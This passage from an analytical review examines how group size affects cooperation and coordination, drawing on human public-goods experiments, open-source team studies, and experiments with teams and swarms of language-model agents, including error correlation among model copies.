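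These results contradict the idea that headcount alone makes people free-ride, but not Olson's argument about shrinking shares, because the experimenters kept the shares from shrinking. Diederich and colleagues, for example, raised the multiplier from 3 in groups of 10 to 30 in groups of 100. A 10 percent improvement is small given how much more the larger group stood to gain.

### Larger groups with the same multiplier

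Isaac and colleagues also tested groups of 40 with a marginal return of only 0.03. Contributions fell to about the level of groups of 4 with the same multiplier, 1.2, even though the marginal return in the smaller groups was ten times as high, at 0.30. With that multiplier, contributors came out ahead only if more than 83 percent of the group contributed.

In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues varied group size and marginal return much more widely. They linked four German laboratories online and ran eight groups for each of 13 combinations of the two. The table shows the share of money that players contributed, on average, over ten rounds.

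| Marginal return | n = 8 | n = 20 | n = 30 | n = 40 | n = 60 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | – | – | – | – | 11.1% | 13.4% |
| 0.04 | – | – | 10.3% | 15.5% | 20.2% | 22.8% |
| 0.06 | – | 12.0% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 26.0% | – |
| 0.12 | – | – | 25.6% | 30.6% | – | – |
| 0.25 | 26.9% | – | – | – | – | – |

Contributions generally rise with group size along each row, where the marginal return is constant. Most of this rise disappears when the multiplier is held constant instead. At a multiplier of 1.2, groups of 20, 30 and 60 contributed 12.0, 10.3 and 11.1 percent. At 2.4, groups of 40 and 60 contributed 19.0 and 20.2 percent, and at 3.6, groups of 30 and 60 contributed 25.6 and 26.0 percent.

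In the widest comparison, however, contributions fell as group size rose, as Olson's followers expect. At a multiplier of 2, groups of 8 contributed 26.9 percent and groups of 100 contributed 13.4 percent. Weimann and colleagues reject Olson's prediction partly because groups of 100 with a marginal return of 0.04 contributed about as much as groups of 8 with a return of 0.25, but the multiplier also doubled between those groups, from 2 in the smaller to 4 in the larger.

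Their explanation is that people contribute more when the advantage of cooperating is more obvious. They measure this advantage by the gap between the marginal return and 1/n, the return at which a group of n people breaks even on a contribution. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 and groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 both have a gap of 0.01, and they did contribute similar amounts. A curve based on the gap fitted best in nine of twelve sets of regressions. However, at a multiplier of 1.2, the gap for groups of 60 is a third of the gap for groups of 20, yet contributions barely differ.

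*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest comparison of group sizes. About 100 people in one group and 1,000 in another each received ten points a day for two weeks and decided how many to contribute. The multiplier was 10 in both groups, so each point contributed returned 0.1 points to the contributor in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger one. Average contributions were indistinguishable between the groups. They started at a little under half of the points and declined slowly after the first few rounds. Changing what players saw had a clearer effect. When they saw how many people had contributed each amount instead of the average contribution, they moved towards giving everything or nothing.

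The experiment had only one group of each size, although random samples of 100 people from the larger group behaved much like the whole. It was also a milder test of free riding than the tenfold drop in marginal return suggests, because the temptation to free-ride was already close to its maximum in the smaller group. Players lost 0.90 points for each point they contributed in the group of 100, and 0.99 in the group of 1,000. The result supports using groups of 100 as a guide to groups of 1,000, but it does not justify using groups of 4 that way.

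### Why groups of middling size may do best

In many real cases, the benefit of cooperation grows with the number of contributors and then levels off. For example, once a hospital has enough blood for the victims of an attack, another donor adds no benefit. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) built a game with this feature and found that groups of intermediate size cooperated most. Cooperation peaked at 15 members, although they had expected it to start falling beyond 10.

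One explanation is that people cooperate more when full cooperation is worth more. If so, cooperation should rise with group size until that benefit levels off, then fall. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) reports two experiments that fit this explanation. People contributed more in larger groups in a public goods game with a constant marginal return, but cooperated less in larger groups in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, where extra members did not add to the benefit of full cooperation.

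In a later test, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019, *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*) found no peak. They asked the same people to choose whether to cooperate in groups of 40 down to 5, with a benefit that levelled off at 10 or 20 members. Cooperation rose with group size, and the odds that a person cooperated were about 80 percent higher in a group of 40 than in a group of 5. But everyone played in the largest group first and the smallest last, over several months, so the same pattern would appear if people became less willing to cooperate as the experiment went on.

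Field evidence also points to a peak. *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action* (Yang et al., 2013) examines groups of households in China's Wolong Nature Reserve, each of which monitored one parcel of forest. After controlling for other differences between groups, the study found that medium-sized groups did the most monitoring and that their parcels gained the most forest cover.

Yang and colleagues explain this by two opposing forces. As a group grows, each household is more tempted to leave the patrols to others, and members put more effort into communicating and checking on one another. But a small group may lack the labour, time and money for patrols, while a larger one can spare people to catch and punish free riders. Extra households therefore help while labour is scarce, but do harm once free riding and the effort of organising grow faster than the group's resources.

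Unlike most players in laboratories, the households in Wolong could talk and enforce rules. The peak is therefore evidence about the combined effect of group size, resources and enforcement, and we can't tell from it how much free riding would grow if only group size changed. The best size would probably differ in a forest that was easier to patrol.

### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues had language models write the strategies for their simulated games. Each prompt described a game and asked for a strategy with one of two attitudes. The Collective prompts used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and the Selfish prompts used words such as "selfish" and "opportunistic". The model described its strategy in ordinary language, then turned it into a short program. Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote 9,216 programs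 in total, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game.

One of Claude's altruistic programs for the public goods game cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating as long as at least half of the other players cooperated in the previous round. If fewer did, it cooperates with a probability that drops in steps to 25 percent. One of GPT's selfish programs defects in the first and last rounds and stops cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others cooperated.

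The researchers first ran groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 with a fixed mix of Collective and Selfish programs. In the common-pool game, groups of Collective programs written by Claude or GPT did well at every size. Gemini's Collective programs reached only about half the attainable welfare in groups of 64. In the collective-risk game, groups with a Selfish majority did worse as they grew, for all three models. The effect of size therefore depended on the model and the mix of attitudes.

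The second test let the mix change. Each of 512 simulated users chose a model and an attitude, and the simulation drew a matching program at random. In each generation:

1. Users' programs played in randomly formed groups until each had been in four games.
2. Each user compared payoffs with one other user, chosen at random, and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the probability of user i copying user j was 1/(1 + e^(−(payoff of j − payoff of i))).
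3. With a probability of 0.25 percent each, a user's model and attitude switched at random.

When two users had equal payoffs, one copied the other with a probability of 50 percent. A payoff lead of 0.1 raised that probability only to 52.5 percent, but such small advantages added up over 2,000 generations. For each game, Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times with groups of 4 and 100 times with groups of 64, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

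| Game | Attainable welfare, n = 4 | Attainable welfare, n = 64 | Collective users, n = 4 | Collective users, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The collective-risk result is worse than 23 percent suggests, because a group of 64 would score 24 percent if every agent defected. That is above the minimum, since the lowest total in that game comes from just missing the threshold. The agents had practically stopped averting the disaster, and the few who still contributed lowered the total slightly.

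### What else changed between 4 and 64 agents

In the public goods game, the multiplier stayed fixed at 2 as the group grew, so the marginal return on a contribution fell from 0.5 to 0.031. This gave agents in the larger group a much stronger incentive to free-ride, so the fall in welfare from 65 to 4 percent cannot be attributed to size alone.

The incentive to contribute also changed with group size in the **collective-risk game**, although each member of a successful group still received 2 units. A contribution benefits the contributor only if the group would fall one contribution short of the threshold without it. In a group of 4, this happens when exactly one of the other three contributes, and in a group of 64, when exactly 31 of the other 63 do. If each of the others contributes half the time, the probabilities are 37.5 percent and 9.9 percent. The expected private benefit of a contribution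 that costs 1 unit is therefore 0.75 units in the smaller group and 0.20 in the larger one.

In the common-pool game, a player who harvests intensively takes 2 extra units from a full stock whether the group has 4 players or 64, but the whole group shares the resulting loss in future harvests. Suppose one player harvests intensively once and everyone otherwise shows restraint. In a group of 4, the stock in the next round is 13.5 units instead of 16, and the harvester loses about 0.7 units over the following rounds while the stock recovers. In a group of 64, the stock is about 254 units instead of 256, and the harvester loses about 0.03.

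| Game | Private incentive to cooperate | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Return on a contributed unit | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Collective risk | Expected return on a contributed unit, if others contribute half the time | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Common-pool resource | Later loss avoided by not taking 2 extra units | 0.7 | 0.03 |

Size and incentive therefore changed together in all three games. The diluted incentive would affect the imitation process even if the models ignored it when writing their strategies, because users copy strategies with higher payoffs. Evidence on whether models respond to such incentives is mixed. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that three older models cooperated more as the multiplier rose from 1.1 to 2.9. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites work in which contributions to a public good could stay the same even when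 the good returned nothing.

Dilution is probably not the whole explanation either. In the public goods game, the share of attainable welfare equals the share of players who contribute, so the results can be compared with those for people. At the same multiplier of 2, people's contributions halved between groups of 8 and 100, while the artificial agents' contributions fell by more than 90% between groups of 4 and 64. The simulation started with a smaller group, which makes the dilution greater, but its agents, unlike the people, also spent 2,000 generations copying whoever earned most.

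Larger groups can also do worse for statistical reasons. If every agent in the collective-risk game contributes 40 percent of the time, a group of 4 reaches its threshold in 52 percent of rounds, but a group of 64 does so in only about 7 percent, because chance rarely lifts a large group far above its average. If the agents contribute 60 percent of the time, the larger group does better, reaching its threshold in 96 percent of rounds compared with 82 percent for the smaller group. Growth can therefore make failure or success more likely even when individual agents behave the same way.

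Random grouping also makes all-Collective groups more common when groups are small. If half of all users choose the Collective attitude, on average one in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of Collective programs, while a group of 64 practically never does. Willis and colleagues suggest that these all-Collective groups sustain the attitude when n = 4 because their members earn so much. Raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 hardly changed the results, so the advantage does not seem to depend on a few users being lucky in their partners.

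The agents were anonymous, could not communicate and saw only the previous round's number of cooperators. In a group of 4, one defection lowers the share of cooperators that each other player sees by a third, which may be enough to make a program like Claude's stop cooperating reliably. In a group of 64, it lowers that share by less than 2 percent, so a defection is less likely to provoke a response. The results suggest a risk in large anonymous groups, but they do not show how agents would behave if they could identify and respond to one another.

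### Separating size from diluted incentive

Free riding among people does not always increase with group size. When the marginal return was held constant, groups of up to 100 contributed at least as much as smaller groups in most of these experiments. However, *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* cites one experiment in which groups of 8 contributed less than groups of 4 when the return was 0.75. When the multiplier was held constant, the results ranged from no visible change in contributions to a fall by half. Willis and colleagues showed that large groups of language-model agents can do far worse under a fixed multiplier, but they did not show how much of the harm came from size itself.

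Raising the multiplier to hold the marginal return at 0.5 would not settle this, because full cooperation would then be worth 16 times as much in a group of 64 as in a group of 4. Dividing the benefit unequally avoids this problem. If each contributed unit returns 0.5 to its contributor and splits another 1.5 among the other members, a contributor loses a net 0.5 at any group size, and everyone ends with 2 if all contribute and 1 if none do. The same method can give a group of 4 the weak incentive that equal division gives a group of 64.

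| Group size | Contributor gets back 0.5 | Contributor gets back 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each other member gets 0.5 (the original small group) | Each other member gets 0.656 |
| 64 | Each other member gets 0.024 | Each other member gets 0.031 (the original large group) |

If diluted incentive caused the collapse, groups of 4 should collapse in the right-hand column and groups of 64 should recover in the left-hand one. If welfare stayed low in groups of 64 even when contributors got back 0.5, something else about size would be the cause, such as the weaker response to each defection. Researchers could first run the existing programs under the new payoffs to isolate the effect of imitation. They could then ask the models for new strategies to see whether the models themselves respond to the incentive. Running the same four combinations with people would show whether group size affects people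 and models for the same reason.

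## Do coordination costs outgrow the gains from more workers?

Coordination takes time even in a team without free riders. Measurements of real teams can show whether the time spent coordinating outgrows the gain from extra workers. Open-source software projects are useful to study because volunteers choose their own tasks and every change they make is publicly recorded. Two research groups at ETH Zurich used such records and reached opposite conclusions.

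### Two measurements of open-source teams

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More*, examined 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows, counted the active developers (c) and their commits, or saved sets of changes (R), in each window, and fitted the scaling law R ∝ c^β. The average exponent was about 4/3, so doubling the number of active developers multiplied output by about 2.5 and raised output per developer by 26 percent. The universal scalability law cannot produce this result, because its waiting and pairwise costs can only lower output per worker.

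One possible explanation is that developers prompt each other to do more, as when someone adds a feature with a fault that someone else then fixes. The other, which requires no interaction, is that a larger group is more likely to include one of the few developers who contribute far more than the rest. Suppose the share of developers who make more than r commits falls as r^(−μ). Among c developers, the expected number who exceed r is then c × r^(−μ), which equals one when r = c^(1/μ), so the most prolific member typically makes about c^(1/μ) commits. If μ is below 1, this person makes so many of the commits that the group's total also grows as c^(1/μ), and a μ of 0.75 gives the exponent of 4/3.

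Prolific developers probably don't explain the whole effect. For the Apache web server, Sornette and colleagues estimated μ at 0.92, which would give an exponent of about 1.09, but they measured about 1.5. Busy periods may explain some of the difference. In the week before a release, more developers contribute and each does more, so output per developer would rise with team size even if neither caused the other.

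Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reported the opposite result in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016). The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who found that each person contributes less as a group grows. Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 contributors. They counted developers as team members if they had made a commit in the past 295 days, because those who stay away longer have only about a 10 percent chance of returning. They measured output by the amount of text that developers changed in a week.

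*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that output per team member scaled with team size to the power −0.86. Doubling the team therefore lowered output per member by 45 percent and raised total output by only 10 percent. The fit was loose, with team size accounting for about a quarter of the variation.

### Why the results have opposite signs

The definition of a team can by itself reverse the result. Suppose a project has ten regular developers, and forty newcomers each send in one small fix over the next nine months, with about one fix arriving each week. By the 295-day count, the team has grown from 10 to 50 and output per member has fallen by nearly 80 percent, although nobody has become less productive. By the five-day count, the team has grown only from 10 to 11. But the five-day count can miss a real coordination cost, because developers who spend the week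 waiting for someone else's decision make no commits and so aren't counted.

Maillart and Sornette attributed the disagreement mainly to the choice of projects. Of the 164 projects in the first study, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, while Scholtes and colleagues had excluded projects of that size. Maillart and Sornette concluded that output grows faster than team size only up to about 30 to 50 simultaneous contributors, and that the opposite may hold for larger projects. They also objected to using averages, which are unstable when a few people do most of the work.

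Another dispute concerned commits as a measure of output. Scholtes and colleagues had argued that commits must rise at least in proportion to the number of active developers, because each one makes at least one commit. Maillart and Sornette answered with a counterexample. If the most active developer makes 10 commits and the nth makes 10/√n, then 5 developers make 32 commits and 25 developers make 86, only 2.7 times as many. Commits can therefore grow more slowly than the number of developers, but the example works only up to 100 developers, because beyond that the least active would make less than one commit each.

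In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested the explanation by applying each group's method to the other's projects. The method mattered more than the choice of projects. They also found a bias in each method and repeated the analysis without those biases. The table shows the number of projects in which output grew faster than team size.

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
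|---|---|---|
| Sornette's original method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's method with all periods included | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's original method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Sornette's method averaged the exponents from successive 250-day periods but left out periods in which the relationship was not statistically significant. Exponents near zero usually fail that test, so leaving them out raised the average. Scholtes's method included each project's first days online, when a few founders may upload code they wrote over months or years. Such uploads make small teams look extremely productive.

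Even after both corrections, 85 percent of projects show faster-than-proportional growth by one method and 37 percent by the other. Gut and Goldman did not vary the window length, so the difference between counting a team over 5 days and over 295 days may explain much of the remaining gap.

Other findings suggest that larger teams may lose productivity because their developers depend more on one another's code. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Gote and colleagues that found slight gains from size in teams of fewer than 20 and losses in larger ones. Developers also produced less when more of their edits were to code that someone else had written. Scholtes and colleagues had similarly found that productivity fell most steeply in projects where growth most increased the number of colleagues whose changes each developer had to build on. If these patterns are causal, a large project could avoid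 much of the loss by keeping its parts separate.

### An experiment on crisis mapping

Project records cannot show how team size affects performance, because successful projects attract more developers. Andrew Mao and colleagues set the team sizes themselves in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016). Their 47 teams, of 1 to 32 people, worked online on a realistic crisis-mapping task, sorting reports about a disaster and placing the events on a map.

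In a crisis mapping task, team members put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they chose easier and less productive parts of the work. But they collaborated more as teams grew, and the largest teams did better than an equal number of independent workers. Since the number of workers was the same, the advantage must come from working together. However, crisis mapping suits large teams because two people can check different reports without waiting for each other.

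### Small teams of language-model agents

Kim and colleagues held computation constant in their experiments, which makes the cost of coordination easier to see. The main comparison used teams of at most four agents in four arrangements. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams reported to a coordinating agent, decentralised teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams did both. Averaged across models, the best arrangement did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, and the worst did 70.0 percent worse than a single agent on planning.

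| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Extra turns compared with one agent | Messages per turn | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | 0 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | 5.1 |

All the arrangements had about 4,800 tokens per task on average, so a single agent could spend about 670 tokens on each turn (one step of reasoning and response), while a hybrid team could spend only about 110. More discussion therefore left fewer tokens for reasoning.

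The last column estimates how much extra work resulted from errors that passed between agents or went uncorrected. Independent teams, with a value of 17.2, failed 63 percent of tasks, compared with 53 percent for a single agent, so the value does not mean 17 times as many failures. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other coordination measures, error spread had no significant overall effect on performance. The figures suggest that checking contains errors, but they do not establish that errors caused the differences in success.

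Records of individual runs show why the task mattered so much. In the planning benchmark, agents craft objects in Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team divided the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although the inventory was already visible and looking up the recipe took no time. All four multi-agent arrangements did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on this benchmark. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study regulation and news while others examined company filings and operations, which gave the coordinator useful findings to combine.

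Kim and colleagues also fitted a power law in which the number of turns grew as team size to the power 1.72. They concluded that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little computation to reason well. This limit does not apply to all agent teams. In their smaller web-browsing test of up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The number of turns also depended heavily on how the agents were organised, ranging from 11.4 for three independent agents to 26.1 for three that debated.

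Discussion may also become harder to use as more agents join. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one to eight copies of a model discussed exam questions in turn for three rounds. Each agent read everything said so far, and the first agent gave the final answer after the discussion. The total number of earlier contributions read during the discussion, counting repeats, rises from three with one agent to 276 with eight.

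Teams built from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters only got worse as they grew. With models of 70 or 72 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise and then fall, but extra agents badly hurt logical reasoning, where the larger Llama model's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than with one.

The length of the conversation alone does not seem to explain the decline. When Li and colleagues added neutral filler so that the text had the same total length for every team size, the larger Qwen model's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8 percent with two agents to 72.6 percent with four, then fell to 64.7 percent with eight. The test is limited, however, because filler is easier to ignore than seven other agents' arguments.

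These samples are too small to establish a best team size. Teams of each size answered the 17 questions in each subject three times, so the rise in algebra was six correct answers out of 51 and the fall was four. Chance could easily produce changes of that size. The 27-point fall in logical reasoning, or 14 answers out of 51, is stronger evidence that adding agents can reduce accuracy.

### Combining the work of hundreds of agents

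Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied much larger populations, of 8 to 512 agents, in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* They gave larger populations more work so that agents did not run out of things to do. All agents in a run used the same model and communicated through networks that the experimenters set. The models included GPT-4o mini and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which are weak by current standards.

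Venkatesh and Cui recorded about 1.5 million steps in which an agent delegated a subtask, revised a claim, contradicted one or merged several into one. They grouped claims that descended from the same starting claim into a "cascade". Short cascades in small populations had about one merge for every five steps that extended the cascade, while the largest 1 percent of cascades in populations of 512 agents had one for every fourteen. Venkatesh and Cui call this an integration bottleneck, meaning that agents open new lines of work faster than they combine them.

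That comparison changes both population and cascade length, so it does not isolate the effect of population. The largest cascade grew as N^0.85, while the largest number of claims combined in one merge grew as N^0.42. At these rates, going from 8 agents to 512 would make the largest cascade 34 times larger and the largest merge six times larger. But chance would produce much of the growth in cascades, since the largest of many cascades is usually larger than the largest of a few. On this basis, Venkatesh and Cui predict an exponent of 0.82.

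About 68 percent of the runs with the most intense coordination failed, and the failed runs had fewer merges and more contradictions than the successful ones. Hard tasks could cause both the contradictions and the failures, so a better test was to require agents to merge existing work whenever new branches outnumbered merges by too much. This raised task success by 2 percent for question answering in a chain of agents and by 12 percent for planning in a densely connected network. Too little merging therefore caused some of the failures, although the gains were modest.

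Merging through a single agent can create a different bottleneck. Cursor's agents had earlier queued for a locked file. When engineers let agents of equal rank write without a lock, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The engineers next divided them into planners, which found work and could appoint other planners for parts of the project, and workers, which each completed a task without consulting other workers. They also added a role for checking and combining changes, but it slowed the system down, so they removed it and left workers to resolve conflicts.

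With this layered arrangement, hundreds of agents worked on the same codebase at once, and one run produced more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. This shows that a layered group need not be limited by the difficulties of a flat one. How much the layers contributed is unknown, because Cursor did not report a controlled comparison of the arrangements, and lines of code are a poor measure of quality.

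### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic varied the number of agents and the model in its software experiment. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. It made little difference whether a swarm was told only to form teams and cooperate, was given a list of teams to form, or had one agent as chief executive.

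For the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that agents merged fell steeply as swarms grew. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 swarm proposed 980, but both completed few of them. Proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Swarms of newer models merged most of their proposals even with 80 agents.

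Some of the newer models avoided conflicts by barely working together. Anthropic measured code sharing as the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents had written, so an agent that wrote 80 percent of every file it worked on would score 0.2. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had very low scores, and their agents mostly kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

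Keeping to separate files is not necessarily a failure, since open-source developers also seem to produce more when they edit less of each other's code. But the parts of a game have to work together, and the merge rate does not measure whether they do. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces, steep learning curves and speeds unsuited to people. Anthropic blamed the models' poor taste in games, which would affect a swarm of any size.

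The experiment therefore shows that newer models can handle more simultaneous changes, but not that larger swarms build better software. A single agent with the same total computation might have built an equally bad game. The results may also not apply to swarms that mix different models, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

### Stable quality from 64 to 256 agents

Dochkina reports the most favourable result for large groups. Quality, on a scale from 0.25 to 1, barely changed when the number of GPT-4.1 mini agents quadrupled.

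| Agents | Average quality | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.964 | 10.9 minutes |
| 96 | 0.962 | 10.9 minutes |
| 128 | 0.958 | 11.5 minutes |
| 256 | 0.967 | 13.0 minutes |

The tasks came from the easiest of four levels. Each involved one field, such as a security review, and three to five steps that did not depend on one another. Since 64 agents already scored 0.964, more agents could hardly have improved the score, and five steps do not need 256 agents. About 45 percent of the 256 agents stayed idle, which probably limited the harm they could do. On the hardest tasks, which involved incomplete information and conflicting interests, teams of 32 and 64 scored only 0.614 on average. Dochkina did not extend that test to 256 agents, so the stability at the easiest level is weak evidence about work that requires close coordination.

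The same language model graded every team size, so scores that were too high by the same amount would not distort the comparison. The comparison could still favour larger teams if they wrote more and the model scored long answers higher. Dochkina acknowledges this possible bias and proposes having people grade a sample. The four-point grading scales also make it hard to distinguish between very good answers.

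The token counts are another reason to doubt that the extra agents did much. In a separate series with fixed roles, total use rose only from 3,164 tokens with 8 agents to 3,537 with 64. If these totals cover every agent, the average fell from about 400 tokens per agent to 55, or roughly forty words. By comparison, sixteen agents working in sequence on harder tasks used about 2,300 tokens each. Most of the 64 agents can hardly have taken part, so the run was a weak test of whether 64 active agents can coordinate.

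In the larger test, going from 64 to 256 agents multiplied the cost by 4.6, slightly more than the fourfold increase in agents, with no gain in quality. Dochkina's description of the scaling as "sub-linear" fits the series with fixed roles, not this one. The results support the narrow conclusion that, on easy, separable tasks, a large group can leave many members idle and still produce good answers, but at considerable cost.

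### Which tasks gain, and for which models

The best guide to whether extra agents will help a team is how much of the work they can do without waiting for or changing each other's work. Financial analysis and crisis mapping divide this way, but crafting an object does not. Difficulty is a poorer guide. Kim and colleagues gave financial analysis and Minecraft planning almost identical complexity scores (0.407 and 0.419), yet teams did far better than a single agent on the first and far worse on the second.

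Kim and colleagues also found that inefficient coordination did more harm on tasks with many tools, probably because each agent had less of the budget left for using them. This pattern became less certain when they accounted for similarities between results from the same benchmark.

They also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. A good single agent leaves less room for improvement, but 45 percent is not a firm boundary. On office tasks, single agents succeeded 62.9 percent of the time, and decentralised teams did 5.6 percent better. On command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34.4 percent of the time, and centralised teams did 19.2 percent worse. The statistical support is also weaker than it looks, because the result that held up best under stricter tests was that teams also do better on tasks where single agents do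 well. That does not show that adding agents helps less on those tasks.

Their full formula identified the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations, but it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark that was not used to fit it. It is therefore more useful for choosing between arrangements on familiar tasks than for predicting performance on new ones.

More capable models can make better use of a team. The smallest models in the discussion experiment by Li and colleagues gained nothing from extra agents, and only the newer models in Anthropic's swarms kept merging their work at 80 agents. Dochkina found that, in groups of eight working on the same kind of task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5 percent better when agents chose their own roles than when the roles were fixed, while the weaker GLM-5 did 9.6 percent worse.

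But more capable models also benefit less from working in a team. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models succeeded 46.5 percent of the time alone, and centralised teams improved that rate by 70 percent. Google's models succeeded 28 percent of the time alone, and centralised teams improved that rate by 164 percent. In the test of up to nine agents, the performance of decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. After upgrading the model, a developer may find that a swarm of eighty agents now works smoothly but does no better than a single agent with the same budget.

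## Do more agents add independent judgement?

Adding agents may not improve a group's decisions, even when coordination takes no effort. If a thousand copies of one model misread a question in the same way, a vote among them will produce the same wrong answer. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently, so the value of a vote depends on how independent the copies' errors are.

### Effective team size

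Suppose each of N agents is right with probability p, and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p). Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two agents' scores, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right and wrong together. The variance of the team's average score is then

p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For M independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives

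effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, the equivalent number of independent agents approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no team can be equivalent to more than 2. It is as if the agents all copied one answer on half of the questions and answered independently on the rest.

| Correlation ρ | 40 agents | 4,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
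| 0.01 | 28.8 | 97.6 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.98 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model can give correlated answers without communicating. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time on half of the questions and 20 percent of the time on the other half. If one copy gets a question right, the question is probably an easy one, so a second copy is probably right too. In this example ρ is 0.36. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most copies share, so a majority vote of a thousand copies would get only the easy half right and score 50 percent, the same as one copy.

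In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Going from 2 to 30 agents raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. On 5 to 20% of the questions, at least one of the 30 agents gave the right answer but the vote chose a wrong one.

The prompts asked for an answer followed by an explanation, but two of the models reasoned first anyway. Copies of these two models were less correlated (0.66 on average, compared with 0.81 for the others), and their votes gained 7.2 and 2.8 points as the number of agents rose from one to thirty. Current models usually reason before they answer, so extra copies may help them more than they helped most models in this experiment.

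Averaging has the same limit as voting. When the models made rough numerical estimates, 87 percent of the squared error came from errors that a model repeated every time it saw the same question. Averaging the estimates of infinitely many copies of a model could have removed only the other 13 percent.

### Teams of up to thirty

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna examined whether the correlation itself changes as a team grows. They modelled it as

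ρ = cN^(−β),

where c sets the level of correlation and β sets how quickly it falls. This β is unrelated to the majority force, which goes by the same letter. Effective team size becomes N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)), which behaves in three ways:

- If β is 0, effective team size levels off at 1/c.
- If β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but only about as fast as N^β.
- If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N.

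The main experiment used copies of Qwen2.5-7B in teams of 1 to 30. They answered 724 difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), and 1,017 arithmetic word problems (GSM-Hard). Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read its teammates' answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, it read its own previous answer, presented as a teammate's. In the noise condition, it read answers to unrelated questions.

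Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated effective team size mainly from the variety of the final answers. A team scores 1 if every agent gives the same answer, 2 if it splits evenly between two answers, and 30 if thirty agents all give different ones. The table shows the average scores for teams of thirty.

| Task | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| GPQA | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
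| GSM-Hard | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

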